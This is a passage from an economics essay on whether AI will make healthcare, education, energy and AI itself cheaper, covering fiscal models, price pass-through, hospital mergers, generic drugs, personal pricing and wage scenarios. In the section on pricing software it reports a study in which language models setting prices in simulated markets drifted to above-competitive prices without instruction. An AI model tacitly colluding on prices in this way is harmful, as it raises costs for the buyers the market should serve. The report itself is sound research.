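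Cost disease adds less than 0.1 point in this scenario because workers get little of the gain. Wages rise by only 2.8%, while income from capital rises by 23%, so a unit of public services becomes just 1.5% more expensive relative to market goods. Cost disease would be stronger if AI made workers in the market sector more productive without replacing them, because wages would then rise more and make public services more expensive. The tax base would also not suffer from automation.

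The model also assumes that demand for public services rises only in proportion to income. If people choose to spend a rising share of their income on health as they get richer, as Hall and Jones argued, spending would add more to the deficit.

Automating hospitals and schools faster would not solve the budget problem if services grow with demand. In the model, the deficit rises by 0.92 points when public services automate as fast as the market sector, compared with 0.83 if they do not automate at all. Each service costs less to provide, but the economy also grows more, so people want more services. All the extra income goes to owners of capital, who pay less tax on it. AI that helps nurses and teachers do more without replacing them reduces the deficit in the model.

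Governments could also choose a middle course between the two cases. Public services such as healthcare and schooling could grow by 7.3% without adding to the deficit, but Europeans would want 11.3% at their new incomes. To get the rest, they would have to pay fees or higher taxes.

The results depend heavily on who owns the new machines and which country taxes the income from them. If foreign investors own all the machines and pay tax in their own countries, the deficit rises by 2.9 points whether services grow or not. This is a concern for Europe, which buys much of its AI from American companies. If European governments could tax that income where companies use the machines, the deficit would rise by 0.8 points with growing services and 0.2 with fixed ones.

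The main scenario assumes that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. If they rose only in line with wages, governments would save 1.5 points, which would more than offset the 0.87-point increase. But pensioners would then get a smaller share of a richer economy, so the budget would improve partly at the expense of people AI was supposed to help. The model also leaves out unemployment, which would reduce tax revenue and raise spending on benefits.

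### Would the United States do better?

Forecasts for the United States look more hopeful. In the Brookings Institution working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the federal deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. Bove (2026), writing for Fortune, puts the saving at $2.2 trillion.

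Effects specific to AI could erase more than half of that gain. People might live longer and draw pensions for longer, and workers who lost their jobs might need support. Income would shift from work to capital, which the United States also taxes less. Interest rates could rise, making the national debt more expensive, and an AI arms race could increase military spending. Even then, the American deficit would shrink, whereas Europe's grows in the main case.

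Most of the difference probably comes from what each study assumes about spending. Bastani and colleagues assume that public services grow with demand and benefits grow with the economy. Much American federal spending does not rise automatically with the economy. For example, payments to people already receiving Social Security, the national pension, rise only with consumer prices. States and local districts also pay for most schooling, so it hardly appears in the federal budget. The Brookings forecast is therefore closer to the European case with fixed services, in which the deficit also falls. The Brookings forecast covers ten years and includes interest on debt, while the European study compares the economy before and after automation and leaves interest out.

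The five offsetting forces in the Brookings paper don't include a rise in the relative cost of services. An earlier study, *The fiscal frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024), treated the price of healthcare as a separate way for AI to affect the budget. The saving would be smaller if an AI boom raised the pay of nurses and doctors, which would make Medicare cost more, and larger if AI cut the cost of treatment.

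Other American economists expect growth to help less. Modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale suggests that an AI boom would do little for public finances under current tax policy, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). A government that taxes work more than capital cannot count on growth to pay for its services if most of the gains go to capital.

### How services could become cheaper

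Services would become cheaper if machines could do most of the work. In the care example, if machines did 90% of the tasks, a unit would cost $16.52, even after the 10% pay rise. Any further fall in the cost of machines would then lower the price by almost as much. This has happened before in services that once seemed unable to change, such as retail. A cheap AI tutor that kept children working without an adult, or a robot that could safely lift and wash patients, would make part of teaching or care cheaper in the same way. The savings would still depend largely on whether people accepted a machine in place of a person and whether the law allowed it.

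Falling wages would also make public services cheaper. Bastani and colleagues tested what happens if capital cannot grow, which may fairly describe the first few years. Displaced workers then compete for the remaining jobs, and the shortage of capital makes machines more expensive to rent. Wages fall by 9% to 10% instead of rising. The deficit still rises if services follow demand, but only by 0.47 points.

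In the care example, a 10% pay cut lowers the cost of a unit from $19.13 to $17.58, about 8%. A worker whose own pay has fallen by 10% would find care slightly harder to afford. Care can therefore get cheaper because machines have made it easier to provide or because carers have become poorer.

Price data alone cannot separate these explanations, but pay and staffing can help. The table shows what each would predict for healthcare and education.

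| | People stay necessary and pay rises elsewhere | Machines do more of the work | Pay falls across the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hours per patient or pupil | Little change | Fall | Little change |
| Pay of nurses and teachers | Rises | Depends on their other job options | Falls |
| Relative price of the service | Rises | Falls | Falls |

Staff hours are useful only if results stay the same. A hospital can always reduce them by giving patients less attention.

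### The evidence on productivity

American productivity data do not yet favour any of the three. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Information, finance and professional services are in the high group, education and health in the middle, and construction and hospitality in the low. Productivity seems to have grown faster in the high group, but the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady. A widening gap between the high and low groups would be an early sign that AI is having an effect.

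The gap that matters for healthcare and education is between them and the industries AI helps most. The middle group is a poor guide to this gap because it also contains manufacturing and shops. Official figures also measure the output of services poorly, as Soto and colleagues note. If clinics used AI to treat the same number of patients for less money, the figures might record some of the saving as lower output.

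There is also little sign of the economy-wide pay rise that would make cost disease worse. Carollo and colleagues, who doubted that AI had caused the recent pickup in productivity, found that AI's effects on American jobs were small and mixed by mid-2026. They saw some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations, and thought that most of the change was still to come. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck is more sceptical still about productivity, calculating that slower growth in labour inputs can account for the whole recent pickup in multifactor productivity without any improvement in technology.

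Like the earlier industry comparisons, the St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) found that producer prices rose more slowly where productivity grew unusually fast. This suggests that healthcare would become cheaper if AI makes hospitals more productive, but more expensive relative to other things if AI mainly helps other industries.

### The evidence on prices

So far, AI's clearest effect on prices has been to raise some of them. Memory chips and other things that data centres need have become more expensive, and so has software, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Carollo and colleagues judge that these increases together were large enough to raise the main measure of American inflation.

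Memory has become a bottleneck in AI itself. Nvidia's H200, a leading AI chip released in November 2024, cost buyers $25.27 for each trillion calculations per second, while its B300, released nine months later, cost $17.20, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). But the cost of moving data in and out of memory rose slightly, from $5.21 to $5.38 for each gigabyte per second. Faster calculation helps less when a chip has to wait for data. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's main type of memory chip, according to Soto and colleagues.

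This shortage affects households because many ordinary products also need memory. The Richmond Fed lists computers, phones, cars, smart appliances and televisions. Flat-screen televisions are a common example of a product that technology has made cheap, but their manufacturers now have to compete with data centres for some parts.

These price rises have a different cause from cost disease and may not last. Chipmakers can build more factories, though this takes years. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, warned that demand could spread beyond the most advanced chips before supply catches up (Brown and Irwin, *SF Fed president*, 2026). Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook expects AI to keep pushing prices up in the near term, but expects higher productivity to slow inflation modestly within a few years (Irwin, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*,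 2026). In August, the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) described that slowdown as possible but not yet evident.

Lower overall inflation, if it comes, would not necessarily make care cheaper. Chips and software could fall in price while nursing homes kept raising their fees. New factories can end a shortage of memory chips, but a nursing home that needs more hours of care has to hire people away from other work.

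## When production gets cheaper, do prices fall?

A hospital that finds a way to produce a scan for $20 less can lower its price or keep the money. Pass-through is the part of a fall in production cost that reaches buyers as a lower price. If the hospital charges $15 less, pass-through is 75%. Pass-through depends mostly on whether patients, or whoever pays for their care, can switch to another provider.

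Suppose people in a town would have 100 scans a day if scans were free, and one fewer for every dollar on the price. A scan costs $40 to produce until new software reduces that to $20. If many clinics compete, a clinic that charges much more than its costs loses its customers, so the price falls from $40 to $20. A clinic with no rivals chooses the price that gives it the most profit:

*profit = (price − cost) × (100 − price)*

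This is largest when:

*price = (100 + cost) ÷ 2*

The monopolist therefore lowers its price from $70 to $60 and passes on half the saving. Its daily profit rises from $900 to $1,600. The table adds a town with four equal clinics, each of which decides how many scans to offer.

| | Price when a scan costs $40 | Price when a scan costs $20 | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many clinics | $40 | $20 | 100% |
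| Four clinics | $52 | $36 | 80% |
| One clinic | $70 | $60 | 50% |

The monopolist passes on exactly half because demand in this town follows a straight line. If a 1% higher price always reduced the clinic's sales by 2%, it would charge twice its costs and cut its price from $80 to $40, twice as much as its costs fell. So a monopolist may pass on a lot of its savings, but its patients still pay far more than they would under competition.

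If only one clinic has the AI software, it can keep most of the saving, because its rivals' costs still set the price. It loses that advantage as they catch up, which fits Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept a shrinking share of the gains. If the software cuts overheads, such as the cost of a billing office, but not the cost of one more scan, a monopolist has no reason to change its price. In a market open to new clinics, the higher profits attract them, and their competition brings the price down over some years.

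The economic case for open markets is that free entry and competition between firms turn lower costs into lower prices, and trade does the same for anything that can be imported. Tariffs weaken this effect. The United States imposes them on solar panels, and buyers there have recently paid more than twice the world price of about 10 cents per watt.

Medicare provides unusually direct evidence of how much of their savings health insurers pass on to members. In 2001 Congress raised the fixed amount Medicare pays private insurers per member in some counties, which affects an insurer much as a fall in its costs would. Marika Cabral, Michael Geruso and Neale Mahoney found that insurers passed on 45% of the extra money as lower premiums and another 9% as better benefits. The share passed on as lower premiums was 74% in the most competitive markets and only 13% in the least competitive.

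### Hospitals with few rivals

American hospitals have been losing rivals for decades. They merged more than 1,000 times between 2002 and 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, took action against 13 of those mergers (Brot, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Is There Too Little Antitrust Enforcement in the US Hospital Sector?*). The FTC's screening tools would have flagged about 20% of the mergers as harmful to competition. These tools use an index that adds up the squares of each hospital's percentage market share, so a market with four equal hospitals scores 2,500 (4 × 25²) and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the guidelines of the time, regulators presumed harm if a merger added at least 200 points and left the index above 2,500.

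In *Who Pays for Rising Health Care Prices?*, Brot, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used insurance claims to compare prices at merging and non-merging hospitals before and after each merger. Prices rose by 5.9% on average after mergers that the screening tools would have flagged, and hardly changed after other mergers. Where they could observe premiums, almost all of the extra spending reached employers as higher premiums.

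They then used tax records to compare employers whose workers relied on different hospitals. A 1% rise in healthcare prices reduced payrolls outside the health sector by 0.37%, mainly because employers cut jobs instead of pay. The losses fell on people who had earned between $20,000 and $100,000. Daniel Arnold and Christopher Whaley, who also studied hospital mergers, found lower wages instead, so economists have not settled whether higher prices mainly reduce employment or wages. Both studies measured price increases, but if price decreases have the opposite effect, cheaper hospital care could benefit workers partly through more jobs, which would help some people more than a lower premium.

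A 6% price increase after a merger explains only a little of the difference in prices between hospitals. *Same Knee Surgery, Twice the Price* (Whoriskey, 2026) compares two hospitals in North Carolina, using prices that hospitals and insurers must now disclose. Under the same Blue Cross Blue Shield plan, a knee replacement cost about $16,000 in Hickory and about $40,000 in Asheville, a little over an hour's drive away. Whoriskey notes that the Asheville hospital was formed by a merger of the region's two largest hospitals and has little competition. A comparison of two hospitals can't show how much of the $24,000 difference comes from market power, but it isn't clear that the Asheville hospital would charge less if an AI system saved it $1,000 per operation.

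Some towns are so small that one hospital can serve everyone at lower cost than several could, which makes it a natural monopoly. Pauly and Tao (2026), in *Kindling Hospital Competition to Control Costs*, assume that an efficient hospital needs 250 beds and that a market needs about four hospitals to be competitive. On those assumptions, 71% of Americans live in metropolitan areas large enough for competition, though about 42% of that group live where the hospital market isn't competitive by the FTC's index. For the other 29% of Americans, regulating prices may work better than trying to attract rivals.

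James Robinson, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the same October 2026 conference that the case against big healthcare companies rests largely on correlations between prices and concentration. That is a fair criticism of much of the older work, but less so of studies that follow the same hospitals through a merger. Stopping new mergers would save only a little at a time. HealthLeaders reported that mergers between 2010 and 2015 raised spending on privately insured patients by an average of $204 million in the following year. That is more than the FTC's annual budget for enforcing competition law, which averaged $136 million, but a tiny part of what Americans spend on hospitals.

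### What happens when a drug loses its patent

Generic drugs are the best example of new competitors lowering a healthcare price. When a patent ends, other companies can sell the same active ingredient. ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the research office of the US health department, followed 446 drugs in Medicare for three years after the first generic arrived. Compared with the brand's price before that date, generics cost about 20% less when there were about three sellers and 70% to 80% less when there were ten or more.

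Most drugs have fewer than ten sellers. Of the drugs ASPE followed, the 60% with fewer than 5,000 Medicare users a month had about three sellers each. Among drugs whose first generic arrived between 2016 and 2019, the average generic still cost 62% as much as the brand after three years. The Medicare figures also leave out the rebates that brand manufacturers pay insurers, so the true savings are somewhat smaller.

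*Generic competition and price developments in the USA, Germany and Switzerland (2007–2023)* (Hediger, Locher and Vokinger, 2025) found that generic prices fell in all three countries as more sellers entered the market. Brand prices also fell in Germany and Switzerland, but not in the United States, where brand manufacturers could charge whatever their remaining customers would pay. Americans therefore save by switching to generics, which reached 90% of sales once five were available.

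A small market can get lower prices in other ways. Swiss rules require a generic to cost between 20% and 70% less than the brand, with the largest discounts for drugs with high sales. The first generic in Switzerland was typically 39% cheaper than the brand, compared with about 20% in the United States and Germany. In China, each additional manufacturer lowered the average price by about 2.5% of the original brand price, while bulk purchasing by the government lowered it by 18%, according to *An empirical study of the impact of generic drug competition*. The government, as a large buyer that could refuse to pay, therefore had about as much effect on the price as seven additional manufacturers.

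Generics have advantages that most healthcare lacks. A regulator has checked that every version works, so buyers can choose on price alone. Factories abroad can supply the drugs, and a pharmacist can often switch a patient from the brand to a generic without another doctor's visit.

### Letting nurses do more

Caplan expected that letting nurse practitioners do more of doctors' work would make care much cheaper. Just over half of American states now let them treat patients and prescribe without a doctor's supervision. Morris Kleiner and colleagues used insurance claims for routine check-ups of healthy children to compare states as their rules changed. Stricter rules raised the price of a visit by 3% to 16%. The study found no effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums, though these measures would detect only serious harm.

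Results were worse in harder cases. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which let nurse practitioners work independently from late 2016. Whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a doctor depended partly on who was on duty, so the economists could compare similar patients. Nurse practitioners kept patients 11% longer, and their patients were 20% more likely to have an avoidable hospital stay within a month. Using nurse practitioners cost more overall, even though they were paid less. But individuals varied so much that a randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen doctor more than a third of the time.

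Together these results support letting nurse practitioners do routine work, and suggest the savings would be modest. They also matter for the rules on AI clinicians, because the savings from cheaper decisions can be lost if those decisions send more people to hospital.

Convenience can raise spending too. Scott Ashwood and colleagues studied clinics in American pharmacies and supermarkets, where nurse practitioners treat minor illnesses for much less than a doctor's office charges. They estimated that in 58% of visits, the patient would not otherwise have sought care. Spending on these illnesses rose by $14 per person per year, so insurers did not save money, though patients presumably valued the visits.

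### Permission to build

Roughly two-thirds of American states have certificate-of-need laws, which require a company to show that an area needs a new health facility before building it. Existing hospitals can object. Congress promoted these laws in 1974, when insurers paid hospitals largely according to their costs. Legislators feared that hospitals would fill any beds they built and bill insurers for them. Congress withdrew its support in the 1980s, but many states kept their laws.

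There is only weak evidence that opening the market by repealing these laws lowers spending. Christopher Conover and James Bailey reviewed 90 studies and found no clear answer on spending, access or patients' health, although they judged that the laws' costs probably exceed their benefits. States that kept the laws differ in other ways from states that dropped them, which makes comparisons difficult.

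Pennsylvania's 1996 repeal of its law requiring state approval for new hospital services shows one reason new hospitals may not lower costs. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad studied heart surgery, which many more hospitals then began to offer. The supply of heart surgeons could not grow quickly, so the new programmes mostly moved operations from one hospital to another. More patients were treated by the better surgeons, but that gain was only about as large as the cost of setting up the programmes. AI might change this if it relieved the shortage of skilled people.

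### Buyers who cannot judge, choose or notice the price

Price competition can damage quality when buyers cannot see it. In the 1990s, English hospitals competed for contracts from local health authorities, partly on price. Carol Propper and colleagues found that where hospitals had more rivals, waiting times fell but more heart-attack patients died in those places. The authorities could easily measure waiting times but had little information about deaths. From 2006, the government fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that death rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

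Education has a similar problem, because students learn how good a course was only after paying for it. Easy entry and federal aid helped American for-profit colleges grow quickly in the 2000s. Stephanie Cellini and Nicholas Turner compared students on short vocational courses at for-profit colleges with similar students at public colleges. The for-profit students earned 11% less afterwards, although their courses usually cost far more.

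Someone having a heart attack cannot compare hospitals, and people having planned treatment rarely do when an insurer pays most of the bill. Michael Chernew and colleagues studied Americans who had a leg scan, a standard service that patients book in advance. On average, patients travelled past six cheaper places on the way to the one they used. Most went where their doctor sent them, and fewer than 1% looked up prices. If AI let one of those cheaper places cut its price further, the lower price would attract few extra patients.

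Insurers can get hospitals to cut their prices. In 2011, CalPERS, which insures public employees in California, limited what it would pay for a hip or knee replacement to $30,000. Patients who chose a more expensive hospital paid the rest themselves. Robinson and Timothy Brown found that expensive hospitals cut their prices to CalPERS members by about a third within a year, without any new hospital opening. That is a much larger drop than most studies find from blocking mergers or changing licensing rules. But a payment limit works only for planned, standard treatment, and only where patients can choose another hospital.

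### Choosing an electricity supplier

Electricity should suit competition well. Every supplier sells the same product, and households pay their own bills. The wires are a natural monopoly, since nobody would build a second set along the same street, but generators and retailers can share them and still compete. Many American states opened generation and retail to competition in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

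Alexander MacKay and Ignacia Mercadal compared utilities in those states with similar ones that regulators still controlled. Opening the market slightly lowered the cost of generating power, but generators raised their profit margins by more, so customers paid higher prices. In most places, a few companies had bought the old utilities' plants, and regulators no longer limited what they charged.

Retail competition has helped people who shop around. In Texas, Peter Hartley and colleagues found that household prices followed wholesale costs more closely in areas with competition than in areas without. But Ali Hortaçsu and colleagues found that Texan households rarely looked for a better deal, and favoured the established supplier when they did. In Massachusetts, the attorney general calculated that households that had left their utility for a competing supplier paid $176.8 million more over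 two years than they would have if they had stayed. Many had signed up for a low introductory rate that later rose, and poorer households had signed up with competing suppliers about twice as often as others.

### The price of AI itself

AI companies seem to face much more competition than hospitals do. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes research by Epoch AI, which found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

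The price of an ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by 75-fold a year, and slows to about 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer an ability can briefly charge extra, until rivals and better technology bring the price down.

Most buyers' bills have not fallen anything like 13-fold, because buyers keep moving to better models. The table compares several measures. Companies charge for AI by the token, a piece of text that is typically part of a word.

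| Measure | Yearly fall | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed test score | 92% | Epoch AI |
| Price per token, adjusted for ability | 71% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |
| List price per token, adjusted for ability | 40% | Zhu |
| Average price paid per token | 17% | *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* |

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 list prices and found that companies hardly lower the price of a model once it is on sale. Buyers gain when a better model arrives at a similar price. The adjusted price did not fall at all between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish that completing a whole task had become cheaper, though that part of the data covers few of the cheap models behind Epoch's result. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports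 a much faster fall in the adjusted price, over a longer period, but also finds that existing models' prices stay the same.

Suppose a clinic spends $100,000 a year on AI. If AI as capable as last year's is good enough, Epoch's figures suggest the clinic could get the same work for about $7,700. If it always buys better models, it might pay $83,000 for the same number of tokens and get more accurate results. Some of today's prices may be temporarily low because investors are covering the losses of several AI companies.

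### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models help keep AI prices down. Their developers publish the parameters, the numbers a model has learned in training, so any company with suitable computers can run the model and sell access to it. Because these companies sell access to the same model, they compete mainly on price. The best open-weight models that run on a home computer's graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

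*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that companies selling closed models, which customers can use but not download, cut prices after each major release of an open model. Market concentration, measured on the same index that the FTC uses for hospitals, fell from 4,558 to 2,086, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized companies to nearly five. One developer quoted in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) estimated that an hour of AI-assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek.

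Many customers pay the higher price anyway. *State of AI* (2026) found that among users of OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, large price differences had surprisingly little effect on demand. Companies kept paying for closed models they trusted for important work, and used open ones for large volumes of simpler tasks. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading companies also keep lowering the cost of any given ability. In either case, AI is likely to be a small part of the costs of a hospital or school that buys it.

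### Does a firm that buys cheap AI have to charge less?

When AI is a small part of a service's cost, making it cheaper hardly changes the price of the service. In the Kenyan trial, AI cost four cents per patient, so making it free would have saved only that much. The large savings would come from employing fewer people, and who gets those savings depends on competition.

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), which is mainly about how layoffs reduce spending in a local economy, also describes how established firms can replace their staff with AI without making their services any cheaper for a given quality. Suppose anyone can set up an AI-only architecture service that costs $1,000 per house in AI fees. Competition keeps that service's price at $1,000. Customers consider an established firm's work 1.5 times as good, so the firm can charge up to $1,500 before they switch to the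 AI-only service.

The firm now replaces most of its architects with AI. If its work becomes only 1.3 times as good as the AI-only service, it can charge only $1,300, so customers still pay $1,000 for each unit of quality. The model assumes that customers' total spending stays the same, so the firm's revenue does not change, but more of it goes on AI fees. The firm automates if it saves more on salaries than it adds in AI fees, and its owners keep the difference. If AI fees halve, the AI-only service costs $500 and the established firm must lower its price to $650. In this model, customers pay less for the same quality when AI gets cheaper or a new competitor enters, but not when an established firm automates.

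This result depends on several assumptions:

- Each market has only one established firm. If two equally good firms competed, one could use its savings to undercut the other.
- Customers spend a fixed amount in each market. A lower price therefore brings in no extra revenue, and the firm has no reason to offer one. Real firms sometimes gain by cutting prices to sell more.
- Staff are an overhead, so dismissing them does not lower the cost of one more job. Banerjee and Wang also consider staff who work on each job, but the AI-only service still sets the price.
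- AI-only firms already exist, may operate legally, and need no staff of their own.
- Customers can tell how good the work is.

The assumptions fit architecture or bookkeeping better than medicine. The model isn't based on data, so it shows what could happen but not how often it does. Still, its most useful result holds under most changes to the assumptions: an AI-only competitor limits what established firms can charge, even if few customers use it. That limit disappears where the law requires a licensed person, as it does for most diagnosis and prescribing, because established clinics then compete only with other clinics that have the same staff costs.

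### When software sets the price

AI also helps sellers decide what to charge, and could let them set a different price for each customer. Bharwani and colleagues count such personal pricing among AI's costs to households, and blame pricing algorithms for making travel more expensive. They work for Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that campaigns for limits on these practices, for example in its *Shoppers' Bill of Rights* (2026).

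In theory, personal pricing could stop pass-through completely. Suppose a town's only clinic knew the most that each person would pay for a scan. It would charge one patient $90 and another $45, and if its cost per scan fell from $40 to $20, it would have no reason to change either price. It would start offering scans for $20 to $40 to people who could not afford them before, but it would also charge each of them the most they would pay.

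Real personal pricing is less extreme. Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested it with ZipRecruiter, a website where businesses pay to advertise jobs, using machine learning to set each customer's price from a few facts about the business. Compared with the best single price, profits rose by 19% and customers as a whole were worse off, but more than 60% of them paid less. Personal prices can therefore help poorer buyers if those buyers would otherwise go without. They can also hurt people who urgently need something, which is a greater danger in healthcare than in job advertising.

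In December 2025 Groundwork and Consumer Reports published the results of a test in which volunteers looked up identical groceries at the same time on Instacart, an American delivery service. Prices for the same item at the same shop differed by as much as 23%. Instacart replied that it had varied prices at random and had not used personal data, and it ended its price tests that month. The results did not show that prices were higher on average or that Instacart charged people according to their income.

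There is stronger independent evidence that pricing software can weaken competition. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations, many of which adopted such software around 2017. Among the adopters, profit margins rose only at stations with nearby rivals. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them used the software, which suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. Sara Fish and colleagues later had large language models set prices in simulated markets, and the models also settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. If rival hospitals or electricity retailers used similar software, having several sellers would do less to keep prices down.

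Buyers can use software too. In 2018 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, arranged a cheaper deal for a group of households that had been on expensive default tariffs for years, and offered to do the paperwork. About 22% of them switched, saving around £300 a year each, compared with under 3% of a similar group that got no help. An AI assistant could do the same for anyone, every year, at almost no cost. It could also find the cheapest clinic for a scan, but patients whose insurer pays the whole bill would have little reason to ask.

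## Are cheap essentials enough if wages fall?

Lower prices help people in proportion to what they can spend. If prices fall so that each dollar buys 10% more, someone with $40,000 a year gains the equivalent of $4,000, someone with $4,000 gains $400, and someone with no income gains nothing. The exceptions are things that become free and services that someone else pays for, such as public schooling.

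The main objection to sharing AI's gains through lower prices is that the technology that makes essentials cheap could also take away people's pay. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raises this in *Dos Capital*, replying to the investor Garry Tan, who had argued that open markets work much better than redistribution. Mowshowitz writes that if labour income drops to zero, prices fall "and then anyone without enough capital starves anyway".

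Smaller losses of pay matter too. Suppose a worker takes home $4,000 a month, pays $1,200 in rent and spends $520 on healthcare, education and energy, which is the average American share of 13%. Then the worker's pay and the prices of those essentials all halve, but the rent stays the same.

| Per month | Before | Pay halves | Pay and the three prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
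| Rent | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Healthcare, education and energy | $520 | $520 | $260 |
| Left for food, transport and everything else | $2,280 | $280 | $540 |

The worker saves $260 from the price cuts but loses $2,000 in pay, which leaves about three-quarters less to spend on everything else. Even if all three essentials became free, the savings would offset only a 13% pay cut.

Other prices would have to fall a very long way to leave this worker no worse off. If *k* is the fraction of pay the worker keeps and *h* is the fraction that used to go on rent, then:

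*new price level for everything except rent = (k − h) ÷ (1 − h)*

If pay halves (*k* = 0.5) and rent took 30% of the old pay (*h* = 0.3), other prices would have to fall to 0.29 of their old level, a drop of 71%. If rent had taken half of the old pay, it would now take all of it, and no fall in other prices would be enough. The worker could move somewhere smaller. Rents might drop if most people's pay halved, but if most people kept their pay, they would go on competing for the same homes.

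### When pay and prices fall together

Andreessen's prediction that a crash in wages would bring prices to near zero is partly right. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes an economy in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any cognitive work people can do, and robots can do the physical work. Machines are then a perfect substitute for workers, so no employer would pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work.

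Suppose pay falls from $20 an hour to $2. A haircut that takes half an hour of work drops from $10 to $1, so it still costs half an hour's pay. But if rent stays at $1,200 a month, a tenant has to work 600 hours to pay it instead of 60.

Korinek compares this with the economy before industrialisation, when land was scarce and labour was plentiful, so most workers earned just enough to survive. Industrialisation made labour the scarce input, and pay rose about 20-fold in advanced countries along with output. He sees no reason for labour to remain the scarce input once machines can replace it.

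### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek now leads research on the economics of advanced AI at Anthropic. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), he, the economist Charles Jones and colleagues model three scenarios for what could happen to the American economy by 2030. Coyle cited these scenarios for their range of growth rates. The researchers attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they are not predictions.

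The model divides the economy into tasks that either people or capital perform. AI affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of American workers. Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can do, how often businesses use it for them, how much each use saves, and how often it replaces a person instead of helping one. In the extreme scenario, AI can do half of all paid work, businesses use it for 60% of that work, and it replaces a person in 90% of those uses. AI therefore replaces people in 27% of all paid work.

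The scenarios also differ in how many new tasks they assume AI will create for people: one for every two it takes over in the modest scenario, one for every four in the substantial scenario and none in the extreme one. They also assume that people who lose cognitive jobs need time to find work elsewhere, since a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. The table shows the results at the start of 2030, with wages compared to what they would have been without AI.

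| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work that AI takes over | 2% | 9% | 27% |
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
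| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the labour share falls by a quarter while output ends up a third higher than it would have been without AI, so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway. Owners of capital get the whole gain, which raises their income by 81%. Among workers, electricians and builders do very well because their labour becomes scarce. Office workers have fewer jobs and lower pay, so their total earnings are 31% lower.

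Cheaper goods would not make up for these office workers' lower wages, because the 11.5% loss in the model already accounts for any fall in the average price of goods. But the model has only one kind of final product, so it cannot show whether healthcare becomes cheaper than other things, or rent more expensive. It also understates some people's losses, because workers in the model who change occupation immediately earn the going wage in the new one, whereas real workers who switch usually start lower.

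The results for pay depend heavily on how quickly businesses can add capital such as computers and buildings. In the extreme scenario, the average wage ends up 30% higher than without AI if they can add it very easily, but 9% lower if they add it only slowly, because capital becomes expensive to rent and its owners take more of the gain. It is also uncertain how far cognitive workers would lose pay and how far they would lose jobs. If their wages adjusted immediately, they would end up 42% lower, with hardly any extra unemployment. If their wages adjusted very slowly, pay would barely change, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

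Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, could keep cognitive workers' income where it would have been without AI and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They note that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. Anthropic's Jack Clark told NPR (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the*, 2026) that such fast growth would give governments options "unimaginable today", and that governments should get ready to spend.

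### If machines could do everything

The scenarios end in 2030, partly because the model leaves out advanced robots. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), consider what happens once machines can do nearly all work. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel is the podcaster who speculated about radiologists' pay. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Their argument has five premises:

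1. Until now, capital has needed workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. For this reason Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past.
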